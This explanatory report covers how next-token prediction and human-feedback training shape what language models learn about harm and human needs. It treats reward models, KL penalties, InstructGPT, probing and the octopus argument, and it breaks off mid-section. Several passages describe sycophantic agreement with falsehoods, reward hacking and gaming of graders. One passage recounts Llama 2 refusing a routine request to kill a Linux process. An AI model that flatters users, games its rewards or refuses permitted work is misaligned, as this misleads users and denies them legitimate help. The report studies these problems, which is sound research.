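# What next-token prediction and human feedback teach language models about goodness, harm and human needs

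## How language models are trained on text and on human preferences

A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and assigns probabilities to what might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Companies build the models in two broad phases. First they train a network to predict text, using an enormous collection of web pages, books and computer code. Then they adjust it with worked examples and rewards until it answers questions, follows instructions and turns down some requests. For the early chatbots, people provided the rewards by choosing between pairs of answers.

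The first phase of training rewards a model for predicting text well, and the second rewards it for answers that score highly. Neither objective includes a term for goodness, harm or human need. Yet the finished systems discuss cruelty and kindness fluently, refuse to help with many crimes, and offer bereaved people passable comfort. Researchers disagree about why. The systems might have some grasp of what is good for people, a knack for winning approval, or just a command of how such conversations usually go. They would behave differently under each explanation in situations that training did not cover, so the disagreement matters in practice. All sides argue from the same two objectives, so it helps to state them exactly.

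### Predicting the next token

Software first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training then repeats one exercise a vast number of times. The network receives a passage up to some point and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program looks up the token that the writer really used and charges the network minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to that token. A probability of 1 costs nothing, 0.5 costs about 0.69, and 0.01 costs about 4.6. The loss is the average charge:

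loss = average of −log p(next token | preceding text)

An optimisation algorithm adjusts each of the network's numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then moves on to the next batch of text. This process produces a base model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook with revisions up to November 2026, gives this loss as the usual objective for modern language models. The probability of a whole document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so lowering the loss makes the entire collection of human writing more probable under the model.

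A language model's average loss is lowest when its probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. In an invented example, the words "Taking things from shops is" are followed by "wrong" 70% of the time, "easy" 20% of the time and "fun" 10% of the time. A model with exactly these probabilities has an average loss of about 0.80 at that point. A model that puts 98% on "wrong" and 1% on each of the others has a loss of about 1.40, because it is penalised heavily whenever a writer calls shoplifting easy or fun. A model that puts too much probability on "easy" and "fun" would also have a loss above 0.80.

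The general result has a short proof. The average loss splits into two parts. One is the entropy of the text, meaning how unpredictable people's writing is, and no change to the model can alter it. The other is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between the true distribution of next tokens and the model's distribution:

KL(P, Q) = sum over all outcomes of P × log(P / Q)

The divergence between the model's distribution and the distribution of human text is zero when the two agree and positive when they differ. The loss therefore reaches its minimum only when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies with which people write things. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) likewise describes ordinary supervised training as reducing the model's divergence from the training set's distribution.

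Next-token prediction trains a model to match what people write, moral and immoral alike, in the proportions in which they write it or in which the company's data team kept it. Each token of a swindler's script counts as much as each token of a nurse's memoir. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues noted two problems with this objective in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a 2020 paper from OpenAI. It does not separate important errors, such as inventing a fact, from trivial ones, such as picking the wrong synonym. It also rewards a model for putting probability on all the human text it sees, including the bad text.

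The probabilities in the loss are conditional on the preceding text, and a sermon about shoplifting continues differently from a forum thread where people swap tips on it. A network that cannot tell the two apart will predict both badly. To predict well, it needs some sensitivity to what kind of person is writing and what that person approves of. Researchers disagree about how deep this sensitivity goes. The loss measures only how well the network predicts each text, so it does not favor the sermon's moral view over the forum's.

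Real networks also never reach the minimum possible loss. Most long passages occur only once, so a network has to predict them using what it learned from other text, and the mathematics of the ideal predictor doesn't determine how it does this.

### From choices to scores

A base model makes a poor assistant. Lambert points out that, given the question "What is the capital of France?", it may well continue with more questions about capitals, as a quiz would. Developers therefore begin post-training with demonstrations, in which people or other models write good answers to sample requests. Training still uses the next-token loss, but on these demonstrations, so the model learns to continue a question with an answer.

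Expert demonstrations are expensive to write, and imitating them doesn't teach a model what to avoid. Choosing between two answers is easier than writing a good one, so developers show raters a request with two answers from the model and ask them to pick the better one. Raters may follow pages of instructions or a gut feeling, but the data contain only their choices.

To use thousands of such picks, developers fit a reward model, which gives any answer a single number. The link between numbers and picks is the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons:

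P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of answers A and B. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen. With a gap of 1, raters choose the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, rising to 88% with a gap of 2 and 95% with a gap of 3. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to fit the scores. Developers take a copy of the language model, add a layer that outputs one number, and adjust the network to minimize −log P(chosen answer beats rejected answer) over all the comparisons. Because the reward model starts as a language model, some of its preferences may come from that model rather than from the raters, as Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*.

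The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a request leaves every predicted choice the same, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself, and no point on the scale separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. If raters see two harmful answers, the less harmful one gets the higher score, because the scores reflect which answers these raters preferred, not whether any answer was good.

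### Maximising the score without drifting too far

With a reward model in hand, developers turn to reinforcement learning. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable in future. The objective has two terms:

average reward − β × KL(new model, starting model)

The starting model is normally the one that has already learned from demonstrations, and β (beta) is a positive number that sets how strongly the model is penalized for moving away from it. This second term is the KL penalty. Korbak and colleagues show that if the reward were the only term, the best possible model would put all its probability on whichever text scores highest, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Stiennon and colleagues add that, more practically, the penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text the reward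 model was trained on, where its scores are meaningful.

The best solution to this trade-off has a simple form:

new probability = starting probability × exp(r / β), rescaled so that the total is 1

*EXACT* (2026) derives the formula by considering a small shift of probability onto one answer. For each unit of probability moved, the objective gains that answer's reward r and loses β × (log(new / starting) + 1). At the optimum, this net gain must be the same for every answer, because otherwise shifting probability from one answer to another would improve the objective. So log(new / starting) must equal r / β plus a constant, and taking exponentials gives the formula. The penalty makes the objective strictly concave, so there is only one such solution.

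Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian inference, the rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence. The starting model corresponds to the prior belief, exp(r / β) to the evidence, and the trained model to the revised belief. On this interpretation, feedback changes the probabilities of texts the model could already write.

Suppose a user says that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, which is false, and the starting model has three possible replies: a blunt correction, plain agreement and a kind correction. Suppose also that β is 1 and that there are two groups of raters, one that likes the kind correction best and one that prefers agreement.

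| Reply | Starting probability | Reward, raters who favour kind correction | New probability | Reward, raters who favour agreement | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt correction | 0.5 | 0 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Agreement | 0.3 | 1 | 0.29 | 2 | 0.68 |
| Kind correction | 0.2 | 2 | 0.53 | 1 | 0.17 |

For the first group, the three weights are 0.5 × 1 = 0.50, 0.3 × 2.72 ≈ 0.82 and 0.2 × 7.39 ≈ 1.48. Dividing each weight by their total, about 2.79, gives the new probabilities. The kind correction goes from the least likely reply to the most likely. If two of the scores were swapped and nothing else changed, the same procedure would produce a model that agrees with the falsehood about two times in three.

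The size of this effect depends on β. With the second group's scores, agreement rises to 0.89 when β is 0.5 but reaches only 0.38 when β is 5. The effect also depends on the starting probabilities. At β = 1, a reply that starts out a million times less likely than a rival needs a score almost 14 points higher to become equally likely, and a reply that starts at zero stays at zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that language models seldom give any single token a probability of exactly zero, but that whole answers can be astronomically improbable. Training on text therefore limits which replies feedback can readily make likely.

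The formula includes no check on whether a response deserves its score. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes an early example from OpenAI's experiments. The company wanted accurate summaries, but the raters liked sentences copied whole from the original, so the models learned to copy. The training had successfully optimised for the raters' actual choices, which differed from what the company wanted.

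Actual training only approximates the ideal. Nobody can list and reweight every possible answer, so the algorithm samples some answers, scores them and adjusts the network slightly each time. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) also cautions that an explicit KL penalty often changes little in practice compared with stopping the training early. More importantly for this report, the formula treats each request separately, while a network uses the same adjustable numbers for all of them. Training on the Great Wall example may therefore also change replies about medicine or politics, in ways the formula can't predict.

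Developers can also skip the separate reward model by using direct preference optimisation, which keeps the same objective. Rafailov and colleagues took the formula in which the ideal model is the starting model reweighted by reward, and solved it for the reward. The reward equals β × log(new / starting) plus a term that is the same for all answers to a request. That term cancels when two answers are compared, so developers can train the language model directly on raters' choices.

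### The summarisation experiments and InstructGPT

In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues used human feedback to train a language model to summarize Reddit posts. They filtered a public collection down to about 123,000 posts and hired contractors to make about 65,000 comparisons between summaries. They trained a reward model to predict the contractors' choices, then trained the language model to write summaries that the reward model scored highly. Raters preferred the summaries from a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers) to human-written summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

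Part of that gain came from length, because the raters tended to like longer summaries. OpenAI's own account of the work, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, reports that the models drifted to the longest summaries the rules allowed. After a correction for length, the preference for the largest model's summaries fell from 70% to 65%, so most of the improvement remained. OpenAI calls the reward model "only a proxy" for human preferences and reports that optimising too hard against it eventually made the summaries worse. It also says that the method can optimise for a behaviour once someone has defined it, but cannot determine what the behaviour ought to be. Defining a good Reddit summary is fairly easy, but OpenAI expected more trouble on questions where people disagree about the right answer.

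Two years later the company applied the recipe to general requests. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters in its largest version, and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors, whom OpenAI chose partly for their ability to spot harmful answers, did the labelling. The work had three steps:

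1. Contractors wrote model answers, and the team trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 requests with such demonstrations.
2. For about 33,000 requests, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, and the team fitted a reward model to all of them.
3. The team trained the model against that reward on about 31,000 further requests, with a KL penalty and no new human labels.

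Raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the full GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times its size. A second set of raters, who had produced none of the training data, favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate, which suggests that the model had learned more than one team's particular preferences. Contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, which is decent for open-ended requests but means that trained people following the same instructions disagreed more than a quarter of the time.

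Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not to any broader notion of "human values". Those preferences had moral content, because OpenAI wanted answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, but that content reached the model only through the raters' choices. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that the whole procedure used less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original text training. The company concluded that feedback had mainly "unlocked" abilities that GPT-3 already had.

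### What developers do differently in 2025 and 2026

Developers now do much more post-training than the three-step recipe involved. Lambert describes Tülu 3, a fully documented model from late 2024 trained on around a million demonstrations, most of them machine-written, and around a million preference pairs. Post-training also takes up a growing share of computing time. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, used about 5% as much computing time as training its base model on text, and Lambert expects the proportion to keep rising. By 2026, some developers were training several specialist models (nine in the case of Kimi K3) and then teaching a single model to match them all.

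Developers have also changed the source of the score, and one alternative to human raters is AI feedback. In constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic published in 2022, people write a list of principles. A language model criticises and revises draft answers using those principles, and developers train on the revisions. A language model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a given principle, and these picks replace raters' choices. Many developers now also use rubrics, which are checklists for a single request. For a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibition, a rubric might require exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period, and engaging language. A model checks the answer against each item.

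Other rewards require no judgment of quality, because a program can check whether a mathematical answer matches the known solution or whether computer code passes its tests. These rewards drove the recent gains in reasoning. They have little direct bearing on kindness or harm, since no program can check whether a condolence letter was considerate in the same way. They can still shape a model's character indirectly if, for instance, passing a test by a trick earns the same score as doing the task properly.

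No developer of a leading model has published how much its training still relies on human preferences, and Lambert notes that the makers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training, so the evidence is indirect. One human comparison costs a dollar or more, while an AI judgement costs less than a cent. Yet Lambert concludes that the cheaper methods have not completely replaced human data, and reports that companies widely regard such data as a competitive advantage. Nvidia has described mixing human preferences with AI feedback, and the last stage of DeepSeek R1's training combined automatic checks with reward models fitted to preferences. But Amanda Askell, who leads work on the character of Anthropic's Claude, has described training that character with a variant of constitutional AI and no human data. Written principles may therefore already do much of what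 human raters used to do in shaping models' values and manner.

This makes it less accurate to say that a current chatbot has simply learned to please a room of contractors. The underlying issue remains, because the reweighting formula works the same way whether the grader is a person, a reward model or an automatic check. An AI judge's standard for "better" also comes from human text and often from human choices. As a rule of thumb, Lambert says that human data are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI data are consistent but have more systematic bias. If an AI judge's standard for what helps people is wrong, it will apply that standard to every comparison it makes.

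### What a model represents and what governs its behaviour

The training objectives specify only what is rewarded, so researchers look at the network's internal activity to learn what forms inside it as a result. While a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. A representation is a pattern in those numbers that carries information the model can use, such as whether a sentence describes an injury.

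A probe is the simplest tool for finding out what information a language model's internal activity contains. A researcher collects, say, a thousand sentences, half of them about harmful acts, and records the model's internal activity on each as a list of numbers. The researcher then fits a simple classifier to find a weighted sum of those numbers that separates the two halves. If the classifier also sorts new sentences correctly, the activity contains information about whether a sentence is about a harmful act, but this doesn't show that the model uses that information.

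Steering tests for influence by intervening. Lambert explains a common version. The researcher has a model answer questions under instructions that bring out a trait, such as flattery, and again under instructions that suppress it, and subtracts the average activity in the second case from the average in the first. The difference is a direction, a list of numbers that researchers can add to the model's activity as it writes:

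new activity = old activity + α × direction

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α weakens it. If flattery rises and falls with α, the direction can clearly change the model's behaviour. It is harder to tell whether it does so in ordinary use, because a large positive or negative α may put the network into a state that no normal text would produce.

Probing and steering both require researchers to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network, relaxes that requirement. It learns to reconstruct the model's activity from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Researchers then examine which texts activate each direction, and sometimes find one that responds to, for example, deception or apologies. Any label they give a direction is their interpretation and needs testing.

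A model can represent something without being governed by it, a distinction that arguments about AI values often blur. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. We would want a language model to represent the misconception, but not to assert it in half of its answers. Similarly, in the Great Wall example, after training by raters who enjoy agreement, the model may carry as much information as before that the claim is false, but the training has changed how often it states this in its answers.

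Behaviour that looks like concern about harm can also rest on very little. In 2023 a user asked one of Meta's Llama 2 chat models how to kill a Linux process, a routine way of stopping a program. The model declined on the grounds that it is wrong to harm processes "or any other living being". The refusal was a response to the word "kill" more than to any prospect of injury. Lambert, who reprints the exchange, warns against blaming the training method alone, since data guidelines and deployment settings played a part.

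Three questions about a language model need to be kept separate: what it represents, what governs its behaviour, and whether the governing factor is goodness, approval or a pattern of words. A successful probe for harm shows what the model represents but leaves the other two questions open. Watching a model behave well does not settle the third, because on most requests goodness, approval and patterns of words all lead to the same reply. For example, gently correcting the user about the Great Wall is good for the user, pleases many raters, and is also how polite and well-informed people write. The informative cases are those where the three would lead to different replies, such as a user who would enjoy a falsehood more than the truth, a harmful request in harmless-sounding words, or a grader with a known flaw.

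There are three main explanations for the behaviour. The first is that models learn only the statistics of text, so when they write about harm and kindness they reproduce patterns of words without understanding them. The second is that human feedback teaches models to win approval, and that they serve people's interests only to the extent that graders reward it. The third is that predicting text already teaches a model a great deal about human values, and feedback then selects one of the many characters it can simulate.

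## The view that models learn only the statistics of text

The most sceptical explanation of a chatbot's good behaviour is that the model has learned which words tend to go together and nothing about what they refer to. On this view, a chatbot that comforts a widower or refuses to help a would-be poisoner is continuing the conversation as such conversations usually continue.

The standard argument for this view comes from *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020), published two years before ChatGPT was released. The paper defines form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. It defines meaning as the relation between form and something outside language, what the speaker is trying to get across. Bender and Koller write this relation as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that someone could use e to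 convey. Understanding e means recovering i. If someone says "Open the window!", the intent concerns a real window, which is outside language.

On this view, a base model's training data contain the expressions but none of the intents paired with them. Seeing only one half of each pair does not reveal the other half, so a system that learns from form alone cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets.

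### The octopus

Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and eventually learns to predict B's reply to almost anything A says. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

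The octopus handles small talk well, because its replies only need to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one and asks how B's turned out. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refer to, so it repeats something B used to say in similar exchanges, "Cool idea, great job!" A may well accept this, but only because A supplies the meaning. Later, a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. Bender and Koller say the octopus would fail at this point.

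The story adds the prediction that a system that has learned only form will eventually reveal its lack of understanding. When Bender and Koller entered the bear emergency into GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, it produced the reply, "You're not going to get away with this!" Chatbots now give sensible advice about bears. This is some evidence against the prediction, but less than it seems, because the internet is full of advice about bears and today's chatbots have learned from more than raw text.

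Bender and Koller (2020) define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings, and they say their argument does not cover systems whose training data add something to linguistic form. They allow that computer code might provide partial grounding if it includes unit tests, which specify the expected output for a given input, and if the learner can recognise them as tests. Their argument is therefore about base models, and it leaves open whether human feedback supplies the communicative intents that are missing from text alone.

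### Parrots and moral mimicry

In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and co-authors gave the view its popular name when they called language models "stochastic parrots", "stochastic" meaning governed by probability. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) dispute the view in *Meaning without reference in large language models*. They summarise it as the claim that a system trained only on sequence prediction has no access to the intentions of the people who wrote its training text, and intends nothing by the text it produces.

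In 2022, Simmons proposed a moral version of this view, called "moral mimicry". *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes Simmons as finding that models fit their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking instead of drawing on a stable framework. For example, a model might defend a policy to one user by appealing to fairness and to another by appealing to loyalty.

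The effect goes beyond vocabulary. *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023) reports an experiment that prompted a model to prioritize one moral concern and then asked it to donate money. The model gave 39% less when prompted to prioritize harm than when prompted to prioritize loyalty. Few people would have expected concern about harm to produce the smaller donation, so it is hard to read the result as the model working out what that concern requires.

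Mimicry is roughly what next-token prediction should produce, but it is weak evidence that the model has learned only the statistics of text. A novelist who can write convincing conservative and liberal characters knows a good deal about both outlooks. The results suggest that no single moral outlook governs the model's answers, but they don't show how much the model represents about each outlook it imitates.

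### Can text carry what the words are about?

The weak step in Bender and Koller's argument is the inference that, because people's intents are not in the training text, a model can learn nothing about them from it. Those intents, and the world people live in, shaped every sentence of that text. Replies to the argument differ over how much a learner could recover about either.

One reply is that the relations among words should resemble the relations among things, because people everywhere write about much the same world. If people use "orange" as though it lay between "red" and "yellow", and the colours really are arranged that way, then someone could match the two patterns to work out what each word refers to. There is evidence that the patterns do match. Piantadosi and Hill cite work in which a model trained on text recovered much of the geometry of colour perception, and other work that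 aligned the vocabularies of two languages with no prior information about which words correspond. Bender and Koller acknowledged that if such translation systems became as accurate as ordinary translation software, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, unless accurate translation does not require understanding.

This reply successfully answers the claim that text lacks the information. It is a weaker answer to the octopus example, because the octopus has nothing to match the pattern of words with. In the colour studies, people supplied the colours, and in some studies they also supplied a few examples of which word went with which colour.

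Piantadosi and Hill question whether reference matters so much. Their main example is the postage stamp. A country could make its stamps of glass, or too small to see, or purely electronic, and people would still recognise them as stamps, because a stamp is whatever one pays for and attaches to a letter to have it delivered. Its role among other concepts, such as payment, letter and delivery, determines the concept. Philosophers call this conceptual role theory. If it is right, a model has a large part of the meaning of these concepts if its internal states for them are related to each other as people's concepts are. The octopus lacks the part of the role of "coconut" that concerns looks and weight, but may have most of the rest.

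An advantage of this theory is that whether a model has the right relations can be tested. Piantadosi and Hill thought the evidence in 2022 gave a "promising, partial affirmative". They also listed what was missing, including the goals and desires that drive how people use words, which is a serious gap if the words are about kindness. Bender and Koller would answer that relations among words, however rich, leave out what language is for. Part of the disagreement is about how to use the word "meaning", which experiments can't settle.

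### What feedback might add

The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière accept that reference is essential but argue that some language models have it. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023, final version 2026), they set two conditions for an internal state to be about something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, even if only through a long causal chain. It must also have the function of carrying that information, which it gets when evolution, learning or training keeps the state because the information is useful.

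Text-trained models meet the first condition easily, since people who live in the world wrote the text. The second is harder to meet because next-token prediction strengthens whatever helps to predict words, so success is measured only against text. Coelho Mollo and Millière's clearest case is therefore human feedback. They imagine judges who rank answers purely by how true they are. Training on those rankings strengthens the internal states that help the model to produce true answers. Since the truth of an answer depends on how things are rather than on how people write, those states acquire the function of tracking facts. They add that helpfulness and harmlessness, two other common standards in feedback, also depend on what happens outside the text.

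The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that a procedure as marginal as training on human feedback should make the difference between having meaning and lacking it. Feedback was indeed a small part of InstructGPT's training. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that the objection confuses two questions, because feedback can change what counts as success for a model without explaining why the model is impressive.

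If they are right, human feedback can tie a model's internal states to something beyond text, but the raters' choices determine what that something is. If, over thousands of comparisons, raters pick whichever reply would leave the user better off, training will strengthen states that track users' welfare. If they pick whichever reply sounds caring, training will instead strengthen states that track what sounds caring to raters, which is also a fact about the world. The imaginary judges rank by truth, but real raters can rank only by what they believe. A rater who compares two replies about a medicine, for example, never finds out what happened to the patient.

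The theory is also of little help in predicting behaviour, because it makes meaning depend on a model's past. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider a network trained only to predict text that, by an extraordinary coincidence, ends up with exactly the same weights as a network also trained on feedback. The two would answer every question identically, but on the theory the first would lack whatever meaning the second got from feedback. They add that meaning in this sense does not amount to understanding. In a later summary, they write that a system can have states with content without having a mind, and that the content may be "alien", dividing the world in ways that match no human concept.

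### From "coconut" to "cruel"

The octopus fails over coconuts, ropes and bears, which are physical things, unlike unfairness. Piantadosi and Hill use "justice" and "wit" as examples of words that mean something to people but have no discernible referent. This suggests that the argument from missing referents is weakest for moral vocabulary.

Text is also better suited to teaching a model the meaning of "unfair" than of "coconut" in one respect. A model trained only on text never encounters a coconut, but it does encounter the facts that make an arrangement unfair, such as who did what and who got what, because people can put these into words and usually do. A story in which one sister does all the work and the other inherits the house also often comes with somebody's verdict on it. A large collection of text therefore contains an enormous number of cases paired with judgements.

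Moral words are harder in another respect, because they condemn as well as describe. Calling an act cruel describes it as causing suffering on purpose or with indifference, and also condemns it. The condemnation is part of the meaning under Bender and Koller's definition, because it is much of what the speaker intends. A system could learn to identify the acts people call cruel as accurately as any anthropologist without condemning any of them. The descriptive part is difficult too, since people know what suffering is from having suffered, and a model has only their reports.

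So the octopus argument applies here in an altered form. It gives little reason to doubt that a model could learn which acts people call cruel, but more reason to doubt that learning this would make the model at all inclined to avoid cruelty. Arguments about the word "meaning" cannot settle whether what a model represents also governs its behaviour.

### Does predicting a sequence reveal what produced it?

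Piantadosi and Hill compare learning concepts from text to working out gravity from the movements of the Moon, which is possible because gravity produced those movements. Researchers have tested whether neural networks make this kind of inference, using small worlds where the researchers know exactly what produced the data.

The first famous test used Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip each other's discs. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of moves, without giving it the board or the rules. The version that researchers still study has eight layers and 25.3 million parameters, according to *From States to Dynamics* (2026), and was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves.

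Li and colleagues found that probes could read the state of the whole board from the network's internal activity. They then changed that activity so that the probes showed a different board. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that the network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. The network therefore represented the board and used that representation to predict moves, so it had learned more than which moves tend to follow which.

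The original probes were themselves small neural networks, so the probes, rather than the model, might have been computing the board state. A year later Neel Nanda and colleagues removed most of that worry by showing that a simple linear probe works if each square is labeled "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the viewpoint of the player to move, instead of "black", "white" or "empty". In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) rechecked four well-known probing claims, including the Othello one, by testing how well the input text alone predicted the same property. Some of the claims held up, while the text alone largely explained others. A high probe score is therefore weaker evidence than a successful edit to the network's internal activity. When Nanda and colleagues made such an edit in the Othello network, flipping a square from "yours" to "mine", its predicted moves changed to match.

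Othello is a favorable case, however, because the moves determine the board completely, the rules have no exceptions, and a network can hardly predict legal moves without keeping track of the board. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested a case closer to the Moon example. They simulated planets orbiting stars and trained a 109-million-parameter network on 10 million sequences of positions, about 20 billion tokens. The network predicted orbits in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

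The researchers then tested whether the network had learned Newton's law of gravitation, which makes the force between two bodies proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. They gave it some true forces, trained it briefly to predict the rest, and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. Five samples of simulated solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. In one, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance. The task was feasible, because a simple program given the true masses, positions and velocities led to the right law every time.

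Vafa and colleagues also returned to Othello. They briefly trained networks on small invented tasks in which the right answer depended only on the board, then checked whether two orders of play that lead to the same board got the same answer. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer (the type of network behind current chatbots) that had learned Othello scored 0.703, while one that had never seen the game scored 0.708. When they trained a network to draw the board, it often got squares wrong without changing which moves were legal. The networks seemed to represent the board only as accurately as they needed to predict the next move.

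This does not contradict the earlier finding that the network represents the board, since a network can use a representation for the task it was trained on and fail to use it for a new one. But it suggests that language models may miss some distinctions that matter for harm. Training favors distinctions that help predict what people write next. If two situations lead people to write the same things but only one ends with somebody hurt, the loss does little to make the model tell them apart.

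The orbit result now has a partial explanation. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, noticed that Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, so at the start of training the network treated neighbouring points as no more related than any other two. The network never fully learned how the points were arranged in space, so it could not measure distances. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, added noise during training to keep errors from building up, and varied how much of the orbit the network had access to.

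| What the network could see | Fit for gravitational force (R²) | Fit for the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Last 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| Last 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

When the network was given many past positions, it fitted an ellipse and continued the curve, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did. When it was given only two, it computed something very like Newton's force. The ellipse-fitting network predicted better, so pressure to predict well pushed towards a description of the orbits that was true and useful but did not explain their shape. These are tiny networks in an artificial world, and Liu and colleagues simplified the original problem, so the numbers do not transfer to chatbots. But it is probably true of chatbots too that what a predictor learns depends on its design and the input it gets, and that good predictions alone do not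 show which kind of regularity it has found.

### Which version survives

A system trained only on text can contain more than patterns of words. Othello-GPT was trained only on sequences of moves, but it built and used a representation of the board, which those sequences never described. Defenders of the statistics-only view can still say that meaning, by definition, requires communicative intent, regardless of what a model represents internally. No experiment could refute that definition, but it has no implications for how a chatbot will treat its users.

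A more modest version of this view, which has not been refuted, is that prediction teaches a model whatever regularities help it predict. For harm and kindness, these may be regularities in how people write about hurting and helping rather than in what hurts and helps. A model that learned only how people write about them would still be right nearly all the time. It would go wrong where the usual wording doesn't match the actual harm, as when Llama 2 refused to "kill" a Linux process.

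A good enough imitation would also give correct verdicts on familiar cases, so such verdicts would not refute this version. Applying Vafa and colleagues' method to ethics would give better evidence. Researchers could briefly train a model on a handful of judgements about one kind of harm, such as careless prescribing, and see how it extends them. If it then condemns a landlord who ignores a gas leak, in a text that shares no vocabulary with the medical cases, and does not condemn anyone in a harmless story full of pills and doctors, it is generalising by who gets hurt. Researchers could also do something similar to editing the Othello board. They would alter a model's representation of whether someone in a story suffers, leave the words unchanged, and check whether its judgements and offers of help change to match. If models reliably passed both tests on unfamiliar cases, most of the view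 would be refuted, but if their judgements followed the vocabulary, the sceptics would have been right about what matters most in practice.

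## The view that human feedback teaches models to win approval

On the approval view, a model learns plenty from text about what helps people, and human feedback then trains it to write whatever raters like. This tends to produce models that can accurately represent who gets hurt in a story but don't use that information when they give advice. Raters mostly like good answers, so the difference between winning approval and helping people shows only when raters misjudge an answer.

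The argument is that an answer's score depends only on the rater's judgement, or on a reward model's prediction of that judgement. Whether a claim is true, or how the user's health will be a month later, affects the score only if the rater can tell at the time. So a worse answer gets the higher score whenever the rater mistakes it for the better one.

### The arithmetic of rater error

Suppose a rater reads replies to 100 requests for medical advice and gives a point to each reply that seems right. The rater's judgement is sound on 95 of the requests. The other 5 come from people with symptoms that a doctor should see this week, but the rater always prefers a reply that tells them not to worry.

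If a well-meaning rater makes five mistakes in 100 judgements, a model that does what is good earns 95 points and a model that does what the rater will approve earns 100. Reinforcement learning therefore favours the approval-seeking model. Better raters narrow the gap but never reverse it. With one mistake in 100 the scores are 99 and 100, and with no mistakes the two models tie.

Five points is a small difference on familiar requests, where the approval-seeking model still gives users the good reply 95 times in 100. But if raters would misjudge 40 in 100 harder questions, the model gives the good reply to only 60 of them, even though the two models performed almost equally in training.

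In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues studied the general problem of optimizing a stand-in for the true reward. They call a stand-in "unhackable" if raising its expected score can never lower the expected true reward. They show that it is usually impossible to build an unhackable stand-in by leaving out some considerations or ignoring fine distinctions. Their result shows that optimizing a stand-in can lower the true reward, but not how often this happens in training.

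The medical example also rests on several assumptions:

- The rater's mistakes follow a pattern. If the rater slipped at random on 5 requests, no model could know which ones, and predicting the rater would also earn about 95. Only mistakes that a model can predict give approval-seeking an advantage.
- The model predicts the rater well. If it guesses wrongly on 6 requests it earns 94, and loses to a model that reliably does what is good.
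- The model sometimes writes the reply that the rater wrongly prefers, so that training can reinforce it.
- Training is strong enough to turn a five-point advantage into a change of behaviour.
- No other way of behaving earns 100.

The last assumption is false as stated. A model that does what is good on 95 requests, but has learned a bad habit of reassuring people with certain symptoms, also earns 100 without predicting anybody's approval. The arithmetic is therefore good reason to expect models to learn their raters' mistakes, but much less reason to expect them to learn to aim at approval, which would lead them to exploit mistakes that never came up in training.

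### The human simulator and the direct translator

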